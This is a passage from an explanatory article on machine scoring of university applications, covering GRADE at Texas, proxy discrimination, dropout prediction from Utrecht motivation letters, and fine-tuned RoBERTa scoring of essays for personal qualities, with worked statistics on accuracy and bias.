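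In a quick check, a professor looked for things the program couldn't take into account, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the people who wrote the recommendations. Professors who disagreed with the score did a full review. About 100 applications near the borderline then went to a second round, and the committee made the final decisions at a meeting. The paper's examples of what to look for in a quick check don't include the statement of purpose. For many of the 413 low scorers, it's possible that the program didn't use the statement and no one considered it.

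Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours, compared with about 549 under the old system, a saving of 74%. The estimate is generous in two ways. It assumes that full reviews used to take longer because reviewers didn't have the program's ranking and comments. If full reviews had always taken 20 minutes, the old system would have needed about 405 hours. The estimate also leaves out 150 reviews in which professors read more than they were instructed to, which would add about 50 hours. With both changes, the saving is still about 210 hours of professors' time, or roughly half.

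GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. GRADE was more useful at the extremes, where it could identify about half of the rejected applicants while wrongly including almost nobody the committee admitted. Some of this agreement may be due to the scores themselves, because the committee saw them before making its 2013 decisions. The largest disagreements were over applicants whom GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored in the middle of the range, possibly because the program had no data on their publications.

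### The criticism and the end of GRADE

Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until its developers prepared to speak to the University of Maryland's physics department on 1 December 2020. The day before the talk, Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, criticised it on Twitter. Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that personal statements exist partly to give marginalised applicants a voice, and that GRADE took this away. Other critics argued that the program might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommendation letters often describe women and men differently. Manish Raghavan, who researched algorithmic bias at Cornell University, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups.

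Miikkulainen answered that he and Waters had tested for bias as far as they could. When they gave the program applicants' gender and ethnic origin, it assigned both a weight of zero, which he took to mean that reviewers hadn't used them. This is decent evidence against a large, direct penalty like the one in London. But if the committee had underrated women's colleges, the program's measure of each college would have accounted for those rejections, and gender would have added nothing even though women lost out. The penalty on weights also removes small effects. Graduate school grades got a weight of zero too, though professors presumably cared about them.

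The university's main defence was that at least one professor looked at every application. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, replied that a low score would inevitably influence a professor's opinion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar claim at a selective American university, using 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models on past decisions. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

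That counts against Rolston's "inevitably", but it isn't conclusive. The margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, which would be sizeable when only about 4% of these applicants got in. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment can't show how they would have decided without one. The university also didn't use the scores to reject anyone or give anyone a different review process. In Texas, a low score meant a shorter reading, which could hurt an applicant even if the professor judged the application independently of the score.

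The department and the university gave different explanations for dropping GRADE, and both may be true. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) recounts that, while the developers were still speaking, the department tweeted that it knew such systems could encode bias and had phased GRADE out for that reason. The university later said, in a statement that Texas Standard published, that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in data and software made it hard to maintain. The university declined to tell The Register whether applicants had known that a program was screening them.

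### How copying carries bias forward

The St George's program and GRADE had the same training target (what a model learns to predict), which was the committee's past decisions. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. If the committee marked down a group, a model that does the same will match better than one that doesn't. Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the test treats the same committee's decisions as the right answers. At St George's, a program without the penalties would probably have scored worse in the 1979 comparison. Barocas and Selbst (2014) make the general point in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers from their data.

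Deleting the protected trait, such as race or sex, from the data is only a partial remedy, as a simple example shows. Suppose a committee scored applicants fairly and then took 10 points off everyone in group B. Half the applicants come from school X, where 80% belong to group B, and half from school Y, where 20% do. Applicants are equally good across schools and groups. A model given each applicant's group learns to subtract 10 points from group B.

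If the group is removed from the data but the school is kept, the model matches the old scores best by subtracting the average number of points that past applicants from each school lost, which is 8 for X and 2 for Y. Applicants in group B then lose 6.8 points on average and those in group A lose 3.2, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 3.6. But group A applicants from school X now lose 8 points that the committee never took from them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) considers a similar case in which, for a fifth of applicants, high school is a near-perfect substitute for race.

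### Removing race and gender from a model

How much the proxies preserve depends on how closely they track the trait. Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, using data on 14,915 applicants to a selective American university in 2022–23. They trained models to predict who got in, with and without 13 pieces of information about race and gender. Some models also used word counts and topics from the main essay, two shorter essays the university required, or teachers' recommendation letters.

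The researchers tested the models on 2,983 applicants they had held back from training. Ranking accuracy in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The other columns describe the 10% of applicants each model ranked highest.

| Information in the model | Ranking accuracy | Women in top tenth | Under-represented minorities in top tenth |
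|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no text | 0.884 | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| No race, gender or text | 0.809 | 45.8% | 16.1% |
| Main essay only added | 0.804 | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| Shorter essays only added | 0.829 | 41.5% | 20.7% |
| Recommendations only added | 0.796 | 57.5% | 14.7% |
| All text added | 0.821 | 48.1% | 21.4% |

Removing race cut the share of under-represented minorities in the top tenth by 48 percentage points. Adding all the text restored only about five points, a difference that could be due to chance. This university could still consider race in order to admit a diverse class, so a model that copied its decisions ranked minority applicants higher, the opposite of the effect in London. Removing race eliminated most of that increase. The result is evidence that proxies do not always stand in for a deleted trait.

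Adding only the recommendation letters raised the share of women in the top tenth to 57.5%, well above the share when the model had applicants' gender. The researchers presume that pronouns in the letters acted as a proxy for gender. Removing the gender question from the application form therefore does little good if the letters still refer to applicants as "she" or "he".

The text also added little to the prediction of decisions. With race and gender in the model, all of the essays and letters together raised ranking accuracy only from 0.884 to 0.892, a difference that was not statistically significant. GRADE also got nothing useful from statements of purpose. Admissions officers may still have considered the essays, because word counts and topics miss much of what a person notices. Lee and colleagues suggested that language models might do better, and a model that extracts more information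 from an essay might also pick up more about who wrote it.

Removing race does not necessarily make a ranking more meritocratic either. The 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues cites earlier work at the university where they ran their experiment. In that work, removing race data made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants.

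### The case for a written rule

The best argument for these programs is that people can inspect them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that people accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why they chose as they did. With a program, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. Collier did this in a few minutes with Evans's help. He couldn't have tested an assessor by changing the name on an application, because the assessor would remember having read it.

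IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program. Discrimination was widespread in British universities at the time, but the Commission could point to a rule in St George's program that took points from women and people with non-European names, and medical schools that relied on people had no such rule.

Still, someone has to check for discrimination. The St George's program did the screening for about four years, and the senior committee that reviewed it missed or accepted the penalties. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require organisations to keep their training data and every part of the program for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. GRADE's developers could read its weights, but Raghavan's complaint suggests that reading them does not replace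 comparing the scores of different groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that a program can sometimes correct for bias if it has access to race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race than those students deserve. A model trained on college grades could learn that these students do better than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. A model trained on past admissions decisions couldn't make this correction, because its data contain only the committee's opinion of each applicant, not how the applicant did later. Researchers have since used written applications to predict other things, including dropout at Utrecht University and people's ratings of the personal qualities that essays reveal.

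## Utrecht: predicting dropout from 7,060 motivation statements

The London and Texas programs learned from admissions decisions, so they carried over the committees' preferences. A program that predicts dropout learns instead from what students went on to do. In *To Match or not to Match?*, Soppe (2022) tested whether motivation letters contain enough information to predict dropout. Soppe and five colleagues carried out the study as part of a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, using 7,060 statements by students who began bachelor's programmes in 2014 and 2015.

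These programmes had open admission, so anyone with the right school diploma could enrol. Since 2014, Dutch applicants have had a legal right to a last check on their choice of programme, known as matching. Utrecht made it compulsory. Applicants filled in a questionnaire, did homework, spent a day on campus and took a test. The university then sent them general feedback but didn't advise anyone against enrolling. In the questionnaire, applicants had 10 to 25 lines to explain why they wanted to study that subject in Utrecht. The instructions suggested mentioning the content of the programme, their reasons for choosing an academic degree and the profession they had in mind. The answers ran to roughly 250 words.

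Soppe counted students as dropouts if they didn't pay their second-year fees. The results hardly changed when the researchers instead defined dropouts as students who hadn't earned enough credits to continue.

### Turning statements into numbers

The researchers removed numerals and very common words from the statements, then described each text in three ways.

The simplest was TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a word a high weight if the word appears often in one statement but in few of the others. A common version of the formula is

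$$\text{weight} = \text{count in this statement} \times \log_{10}\frac{\text{number of statements}}{\text{number of statements containing the word}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 statements, and one applicant to a law programme uses these words:

| Word | Count in this statement | Statements containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | 4 | 1,000 | 4 × log 1 = 0 |
| law | 3 | 100 | 3 × log 10 = 3 |
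| courtroom | 2 | 10 | 2 × log 100 = 4 |

The word "study" gets no weight because every applicant uses it. The method ignores word order, so it treats "chose law over history" and "chose history over law" as identical.

Topic modelling finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. The researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each topic as a set of words with probabilities and each statement as a mixture of topics. The program assigns every word in every statement to a topic at random, then goes through the words many times and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are already common in that statement and that already include the same word elsewhere. Eventually words such as "programming", "games" and "computers" end up in the same topic. The researchers had to choose the number of topics, and settled on 15 after trying 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50. They named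 12 of these, with labels such as "computer minded" and "sense of belonging", but saw no clear theme in the other three.

The third description came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with a fixed dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, friends, time and pronouns. It measures how much of a text falls into each category.

### Training and testing the model

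To predict dropout from these numbers, the researchers used a support vector machine. If there were only two words, "law" and "courtroom", each statement would be a point on a chart with the weight of one word on each axis. The method finds the line that separates dropouts from other students with the widest gap, while allowing some points on the wrong side. It then classifies a new statement by the side it falls on. The same principle applies with thousands of words, each with its own axis.

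The researchers trained the models on 75% of the statements and tested them on the remaining 1,765. Testing on separate statements matters because a model with thousands of word weights can fit the peculiarities of its training texts and then do badly on new ones.

Of the students in the test set, 1,312 stayed and 453 dropped out, so a model could be right 74% of the time by predicting that nobody would drop out. To discourage this, the researchers weighted errors in training inversely to group size, so that errors on the smaller group counted for more. At the test set's proportions, missing one dropout would count as much as wrongly flagging about 2.9 students who stayed.

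### Six models compared

The researchers compared the text with information the university already had, including school grades, earlier education, age, gender, programme, and yes-or-no answers about whether the programme suited the student's interests and abilities. In the table, "text" means the TF-IDF weights and "text features" means the topics and LIWC categories.

| Information in the model | Share of flagged students who dropped out | Share of dropouts flagged | Share of stayers not flagged | F1 for dropouts | Weighted F1 |
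|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student characteristics | 31% | 65% | 55% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Text | 28% | 37% | 71% | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Text and text features | 29% | 37% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Characteristics and text | 32% | 44% | 71% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Characteristics and text features | 31% | 56% | 61% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| All three | 31% | 42% | 71% | 0.35 | 0.66 |

The model's precision, *P*, is the share of flagged students who dropped out, and its recall, *R*, is the share of dropouts it flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for dropouts and for students who stayed, weighted by group size.

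Soppe concludes that text alone predicted dropout marginally better than student characteristics, and the weighted F1 scores support this (0.65 for text and 0.60 for characteristics). But the students who stayed account for about three-quarters of the weighting. A program that predicted everyone would stay would score about 0.63 without identifying any dropouts.

The model based on student characteristics flagged 65% of the dropouts, against 37% for the model based on text, but it also flagged more students who stayed. To allow for this, we can average the shares of dropouts and stayers that each model classified correctly. The average is 60% for student characteristics and 54% for text, compared with 50% for random guessing.

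The text model's flags were also barely informative. Of the students it flagged, 28% dropped out, compared with 26% of everyone in the test set. (The published figures are more consistent with an overall share of about 24%, which would make the gain slightly larger.) Soppe argues that precision matters most if a university uses such a model to advise applicants, because it's worse to discourage someone who would have succeeded than to miss a future dropout. At least two-thirds of the students flagged by each of the six models stayed. A tutor could reasonably offer all the flagged students extra help, but a university that turned them away would mostly be rejecting people who would have continued.

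### Why the text added so little

Incremental validity here is the difference in performance between the model that uses only student characteristics and the models that also use text. Adding text raised the weighted F1 by 0.03 to 0.07 but lowered the F1 for dropouts by 0.02 to 0.07. Soppe judges that text hardly added to the prediction.

One possible reason is that the statements repeated what the university already knew. The thesis suggests that the question prompted students to restate what they had already entered elsewhere in the questionnaire. The topics fit this explanation. The researchers labelled one "previously enrolled" and another "applied sciences", after the type of college some students came from, and both facts were already among the student characteristics. Several other topics mostly reveal which subject the student chose. If computing students drop out more often than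 others, a model can learn to flag anyone who writes about programming, but this doesn't improve predictions that already take each student's programme into account.

It's also possible that the statements contained something new and the method missed it. A few thousand short texts from many programmes are not much material for learning the weights of thousands of words, and uninformative words can obscure useful facts such as grades. Adding the TF-IDF weights to the student characteristics cut the share of dropouts flagged from 65% to 44%, so the text seems to have added noise rather than just repeated what the characteristics already showed. Soppe recommends studying a single faculty or programme and using methods that recognise when different words have similar meanings. Modern language models do this far better than word counts, so the Utrecht result doesn't set a limit on what a machine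 could learn from such statements.

The patterns the models found would be hard to turn into a rubric. In the model that combined student characteristics with text features, good school grades were the strongest sign that a student would stay, and a long statement was the strongest sign of dropout. None of the 15 topics was among the 25 most influential predictors. Frequent personal pronouns pointed towards dropout, while frequent use of "I" pointed towards staying. Since "I" is a personal pronoun, those two weights partly cancel out, and neither means much on its own.

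Nobody scored the Utrecht statements by hand, so the study can't show whether human readers would have predicted dropout better. The human scores in the Dutch psychology study described earlier had no relation to dropout either.

### What open admission changes

Utrecht didn't turn anyone away for a weak statement, so the researchers could see what happened to students who gave poor reasons for their choice. This largely avoids range restriction, but the sample is still somewhat narrow because only about a fifth of Dutch pupils follow the school track that leads directly to a research university, and applicants who changed their minds after matching never enrolled.

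The students also had little reason to embellish, or to try very hard. For another part of the thesis, Soppe interviewed 61 prospective students at four Dutch universities about matching. About half thought the questionnaires had no value for them, and some admitted not taking them seriously. This may be partly because socially desirable answers were easy to give. Some students did say the questionnaire made them think about their reasons, which gives limited support to the idea that writing a letter helps applicants choose. But they found days on campus and online courses more useful.

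Applicants to selective programmes have much more reason to work out what readers want. Their letters may be more careful and less candid, so wording associated with dropout at Utrecht could mean something different in them. There is a little evidence from a selective quantum computing course in Peru. *Curiosity Over Hype* (2026) compared the content of applicants' short statements with their early grades and attendance, using topics and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It found some trends, but none was statistically significant.

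### Which reasons go with success

Even if letters predict little overall, a university might want to know which parts to take seriously. *Dear admission committee…* (de Boer, Van Rijnsoever and de Bresser, 2024) examined this question using essays by applicants to eleven selective master's programmes in geosciences at Utrecht. Applicants with an average grade of at least 7 out of 10 usually got in, and the essay often decided the outcome for those with lower grades.

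The researchers used a topic model to find 30 topics, which they grouped by hand into seven "moves". Linguists use this term for stretches of text that serve a purpose, in this case winning a place. The researchers then tested whether the share of an essay devoted to each move predicted the student's grades, controlling for bachelor's grades, essay length, age, sex, region of origin and programme.

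| Move | Relation to master's grades, other facts held equal | Simple correlation with master's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the specific programme | Positive | 0.015 |
| Interest in learning | Positive | 0.005 |
| Research skills | Negative | −0.094 |
| Wish to help society | Negative | −0.046 |
| City and university | Negative | −0.060 |
| Earlier education | None | 0.059 |
| Extracurricular activities | None | 0.029 |

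Adding the moves raised adjusted *R*² (*R*² with a small deduction for each extra variable) from 0.289 to 0.312 for grades over the whole degree and from 0.296 to 0.321 for first-year grades. Both gains are more than two percentage points, over ten times the gain from human scores in the meta-analysis cited earlier. They are probably too optimistic, because the researchers measured them on the same students they used to fit the model, without a separate test set like Soppe's. The data also come from about 820 people who finished their degrees and had complete records, so the results can't show who would drop out.

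de Boer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that intrinsic motivation, an interest in the subject for its own sake, leads to better grades. They advise admissions committees to look for it, along with specific knowledge of the programme. The simple correlations make this advice hard to apply. The two favourable moves have almost no relation to grades until the model takes account of everything else, so a reader who just gave points for them would learn next to nothing about an applicant's later results. And if a university announced that it rewarded interest in learning, applicants would all profess it. The researchers recognise a version of this problem and recommend against requiring particular moves, since essays would then tell applicants apart less well.

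The moves also vary with where applicants come from. Students from Asia wrote more than Europeans about research skills and about the city and university, perhaps because someone moving to another continent has more need to explain the choice of place. Asian students' grades averaged 0.59 points below those of otherwise similar Europeans before the researchers accounted for the moves, and 0.38 points below afterwards, so part of the gap was associated with what students wrote. A machine that marked applicants down for these moves would mark down Asian applicants more often, including those who would have done well.

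A much larger study from Vienna found the same kind of problem with social class. Zeeh, Ledermüller and Kobler-Weiß (2018), in *Evaluierung von Motivationsschreiben als Instrument in universitären Aufnahmeverfahren*, analysed about 16,600 letters to the Vienna University of Economics and Business. The university checked that letters were complete and formally correct but didn't score or rank them. The researchers read about 1,000 letters closely and listed the reasons applicants gave. They translated each reason into phrases a program could search for, which let them count the reasons in all the letters. After merging similar reasons, they had 35.

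They call these reasons "signals" because a letter shows what an applicant thinks the university wants to hear as well as what the applicant wants. Together, the 35 signals explained only 2.4% of the variation in how many credits students earned per year. That figure doesn't account for school grades, so the signals could add even less to a prediction that already uses grades.

Some individual signals had sizeable effects. Students who wrote that they wanted to understand how things fit together earned 8.7 more credits a year than others with otherwise similar letters (a full year's work is worth 60). Those who said they had researched their choice earned 3.1 more, and those who said other people had recommended the degree earned 0.9 fewer. The first signal probably appeared in only a minority of letters, since the model as a whole explained so little.

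The best predictor was the wish to understand how things fit together. It was twice as common among applicants from the highest social class as among those from the lowest, and more common among men than women. Applicants from higher classes also wrote more about semesters abroad and the university's international prestige, while those from lower classes wrote more about career goals and practical relevance. Scoring letters on the best predictor would therefore favor privileged men. Zeeh and colleagues argue against scoring letters for this reason and because the signals are such weak predictors. The university planned to replace the letters with an online orientation test from 2018.

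The features that predict success also differ between the studies. Praise for the city or campus was associated with more credits in Vienna but lower grades in the Utrecht master's programmes. Longer texts were associated with higher grades among the master's students but more dropout among the bachelor's students. Interest in the subject is the favourable sign that recurs, but in Vienna it was associated with only 0.7 more credits a year. A university that bought a model trained on another university's letters could favour letters with features that don't predict success among its own students.

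### Asking students directly

A university could ask students directly whether they are motivated. Epper, Ibsen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting University Dropouts*, did this with 616 first-year students of business and social sciences at Aarhus University in Denmark, and followed them for eight years. They judged their models by ranking accuracy, which here means how reliably a model rates dropouts as higher risks than other students.

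Predictions of who would leave the programme had a ranking accuracy of 0.67 when they used only the facts that a university normally holds, such as school grades, age and programme. Adding questions about students' motivation and expectations raised it to 0.73. Much of the improvement came from asking students how well two statements described them, one saying that they were very certain of finishing a degree at Aarhus and the other "I am very motivated for my studies". Long questionnaires on grit and self-control, which psychologists often link to success at school, added little.

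The improvement was clear only for predicting who would leave the programme. For predicting who would leave the university without a degree, the questions raised ranking accuracy from 0.70 to 0.71, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions may be best at identifying students who have picked the wrong subject, which is what supporters of motivation letters hope a letter will reveal. In a separate group of 442 students, each extra point on the five-point motivation question was associated with about two more hours of study a week. Less motivated students may drop out because they study less, though low motivation could also reflect other difficulties, such as a demanding job.

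Epper and colleagues didn't collect letters, so their study can't show whether a letter would add anything to these answers. Still, the questions take seconds to answer, need no reader and give no advantage to polished prose. The wording of the options seems to matter. Utrecht's questionnaire also had a question about interest in the programme, but the only options were yes and no, and nearly everyone may have answered yes. That question wasn't among the 25 most influential variables in the model that combined student characteristics with text features.

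Only 22% of the invited Danish students took part, and they were less likely to drop out than those who didn't, although the researchers found similar patterns after adjusting for this. A bigger problem with using the questions for admissions is that the students answered them after enrolling, when their answers couldn't affect whether they got a place. Applicants competing for places would presumably all say they were very motivated. The questions are therefore a serious alternative to the letter for deciding which new students to support, but a poor one for deciding whom to admit.

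A sample of the course is harder to fake. In *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors*, Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2016) studied a trial-studying test that imitated coursework for applicants to a Dutch psychology programme. The test predicted first-year results about as well as earlier grades did, though much of what it measured overlapped with those grades. Applicants with lower scores were also less likely to enrol, so the test may have led some of them to reconsider.

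## Pennsylvania and Colorado: scoring essays for seven personal qualities

A program can also learn to recognise particular qualities in an essay if people first mark which essays show them. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 309,594 applications that students sent through the Common App in 2008 and 2009. The team worked mainly at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Colorado Boulder. Among published studies that predate the current generation of language models, theirs probably makes the best case for scoring application essays by machine.

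Applicants had up to 150 words to describe one of their activities or jobs, so the essays weren't motivation letters in the strict sense. But the team looked for qualities that readers of motivation letters also often want, such as enjoying an activity for its own sake or having a goal.

After reading several hundred essays, two of the researchers wrote criteria for seven qualities. Five research assistants and 36 admissions officers then marked each quality as present or absent in a sample of 3,131 essays. Each essay had two officers as readers, but most had only one assistant. Raters found an average of two of the seven qualities per essay.

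The criteria concern what an essay mentions. Writing about a love of running counts as intrinsic motivation, and writing about being team captain counts as leadership, even if the applicant was a poor captain.

### How fine-tuning works

Lira and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. Its developers had trained it by hiding words in books and Wikipedia articles and making it predict them from the surrounding text. To fill the gap in "she was elected ___ of the debate team", a model has to learn that "captain" and "president" can play similar roles. Lira's team then trained RoBERTa the same way on unrated application essays to adapt it to the way applicants write.

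Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a specific task, using a much smaller set of rated examples. For each essay, the model produces a probability *p* that the quality is present. A common measure of its error is −ln *p* if the rater marked the quality as present, and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. If a rater found leadership in an essay and the model's probability is 0.30, the error is 1.20. Training slightly changes the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. If the probability later rises to 0.60, the error falls to 0.51. The team repeated this process for each quality, with separate models for the assistants' and the officers' ratings.

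The Utrecht researchers had more texts to train on, but their program had to learn from scratch how much weight to give each word. RoBERTa already links words with similar meanings, so training on an essay about a captain can help it score one about a president.

The model doesn't check whether a story makes sense. CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?* reports that a sentence about donating clothing to a homeless shelter got a 99.8% probability of prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), while "I like cheese" got less than 1%. Lira and colleagues found that a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter also scored extremely high.

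### Agreement with human raters

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of people. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The machine's figures are correlations with the human ratings.

| Quality | Two assistants | Machine and assistants | Two officers | Machine and officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
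| Teamwork | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Perseverance | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Goal pursuit | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The machine's scores matched human ratings best on the qualities that human raters agreed on most. They matched worst on goal pursuit and, when compared with the admissions officers' ratings, on intrinsic motivation. These are the two qualities most relevant to a motivation letter.

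For essays that more than one person had rated, the researchers also compared how closely the raters' scores correlated with each other and with the machine's. Two assistants' ratings correlated at 0.69 on average, and the machine's scores correlated with the assistants' at 0.74. For officers, the figures were 0.28 and 0.60. The machine's scores can correlate more closely with people's ratings than those ratings do with each other because training on thousands of ratings averages out many of the raters' individual quirks.

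But the officers' figures probably exaggerate this advantage. If two officers' ratings correlate at 0.28, a perfect measure of their shared view should correlate at only about 0.53 with either officer's ratings, by the square-root rule from the first section. The 0.60 may exceed this limit because it compares the machine with the two officers' combined ratings, which are easier to match than one officer's. The limit would then be about 0.66.

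The assistants may have agreed more because they had more training, or because the officers were applying the differing priorities of their own universities. The study can't separate these explanations, but the choice of raters clearly affects the scores. Models trained on different parts of the same group's ratings produced scores that correlated at about 0.9 or more. Between assistant-trained and officer-trained models, the correlation was as low as 0.42 for one quality. So the models are very consistent when trained on one group's ratings, but a university that used different raters could get quite a different measure of the same quality.

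### Equal scores as a test of fairness

Lira and colleagues compared average scores by race, sex, parents' education and other aspects of applicants' backgrounds. The average gap between groups was 0.05 standard deviations for the assistant-trained models and 0.06 for the officer-trained ones, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores 52% of the other group when the gap is 0.06, and 65% when it is 0.38.

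The main exception was prosocial purpose, on which women scored 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations higher than men in the rated sample. The human ratings showed a similar difference. A gap of this size matters more when a university selects only the top scorers. If men's and women's scores followed bell curves 0.28 standard deviations apart, about 16% of women would pass a cut-off that 10% of men pass.

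"No bias" in this test means that groups get nearly the same average score, which differs from both meanings of fairness in the first section. This is worth checking, but equal averages are only fair if the groups' essays show the quality equally often. Suppose 30% of poorer applicants' essays show perseverance, but raters overlook a third of these because they describe warehouse shifts rather than sports injuries. If 20% of richer applicants' essays show perseverance and raters notice all of them, both groups end up at 20% even though the raters have underrated the poorer applicants.

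A machine that learned from these ratings would reproduce the mistake and pass the test. Lira and colleagues showed that the human ratings were also nearly equal across groups, but the same problem applies to them. They also checked whether the machine matched human ratings equally well in each group. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 13% of the correlations with assistants' ratings and 9% of those with officers' ratings differed between groups, and about half of the differences favoured the marginalised group. This is good evidence that the machine copied the raters about equally well for everyone, but not that the raters were right.

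Graduation records provide a check that doesn't depend on the raters. The researchers found that the link between each quality and graduation was about equally strong across groups, which they did not find for standardised tests. But the same score didn't predict the same chance of graduating for every group. With essay scores, test scores and other recorded facts held equal, women's odds of graduating were 1.43 times men's, and Black applicants' odds were 0.78 times white applicants'. These differences could come from things outside the essay, such as whether a student could afford tuition, so they don't show that the essay scores were biased.

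### The link to graduation

About 78% of the applicants graduated from a four-year college within six years. The researchers got the graduation data from a national database, so they weren't limited to students admitted to one university.

The table gives the results for the officer-trained models as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of graduating divided by the chance of not graduating, or about 3.5 to 1 here. An odds ratio of 1.25 means that the odds are 1.25 times as high for an applicant whose score is one standard deviation higher. The last column converts the odds ratio after controls into the increase in the chance of graduating for an applicant who starts at 78%.

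| Quality | Odds ratio before controls | Odds ratio after controls | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.8 |
| Leadership | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Teamwork | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.0 |
| Learning | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| Perseverance | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| Goal pursuit | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.5 |

Six of the seven qualities still predicted graduation after controlling for demographics, test scores and extracurricular activities, but with more than 300,000 applicants even tiny effects are statistically significant. For comparison, an extra standard deviation on the SAT or ACT had an odds ratio of 1.48, a rise of about six percentage points in the graduation rate. School grades were missing for most applicants, but Lira and colleagues report that their conclusions held among the 43,592 whose grades they had.

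Intrinsic motivation was the only quality with no detectable link after controls, and the assistant-trained models gave the same result. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to select students by their enthusiasm. However, these essays were about enthusiasm for things like running, and interest in a degree subject could matter more.

Together, the seven officer-trained scores predicted graduation with a ranking accuracy of 0.576, where guessing would score 0.5. On the 3,131 rated essays, the officers' own ratings had a ranking accuracy of 0.587 and the machine's scores 0.603, a difference that could be due to chance. A university that used the machine would therefore lose no accuracy in predicting graduation, mainly because the officers' ratings were only slightly better than guessing.

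Here too, more consistent ratings didn't guarantee better predictions. The officers agreed with each other much less than the assistants did, but the models trained on the officers' ratings predicted graduation at least as well as those trained on the assistants' ratings.

The researchers also trained a model to predict graduation from the essays without the seven qualities. Its ranking accuracy was 0.626, so the essays contain some relevant information that the seven scores miss. That information might be academic skill or signs of family income, which could help a student stay in college. A university that used such a model would get slightly better forecasts but wouldn't know what it was rewarding.

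### Do the scores carry class advantage?

James Murphy, of the advocacy group Education Reform Now, told Times Higher Education that the approach was a "very bad solution to a problem that barely exists". He thinks colleges should stop using essays or rely on them much less. The article cites two studies that support his view. One is the California study of essays and family income described earlier. The other found that students abandon Common App applications most often at the essay, and that those who do are disproportionately from racial minorities. Better scoring cannot help with this, because a machine only scores finished essays.

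The California result can be reconciled with Lira and colleagues' findings. Alvero and colleagues' model used whatever in the essays best predicted income, whereas Lira and colleagues tested whether scores for seven personal qualities differed between groups. An essay can contain many clues to income, such as commas and long words, that have little to do with whether it mentions leadership.

In California, applicants who wrote more about helping others tended to come from poorer families (a correlation of −0.14 with income), so a score for prosocial purpose could favour poorer applicants. Essay length may also affect how strongly essay content is linked to income. The California applicants' four essays averaged about 1,400 words in total, and the link was somewhat weaker when the researchers analysed the answers to a single question.

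Another possible reason is that each applicant wrote about only one activity. *Inequality beyond Standardized Tests* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed the activity lists in about six million Common App applications. White applicants reported 68% more activities with top leadership roles than Black applicants did, mainly because they listed more activities. The share of activities with such a role barely differed by race. A university that counted leadership roles across the whole application would therefore pick up a gap that may not appear in a single short essay.

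The claim that essays carry class advantage is true of their text, but these scores give it little support. Murphy's other complaint, that scoring essays isn't worth doing at all, has stronger support, because the gain after controls is around one percentage point or less for most of the qualities.

### Learning a named quality instead of a decision

The London and Texas programs could learn from anything that had influenced earlier committees, including an applicant's surname or college. Lira and colleagues' raters had only an anonymous essay and a list of qualities to look for, which removes many of the ways prejudice could affect their ratings. Scoring each quality separately also makes mistakes easier to fix than in a single prediction of whether the committee would admit someone. If a university suspects that its leadership ratings are unfair, it can have other people rate the same essays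 again, or drop leadership and keep the other six scores.

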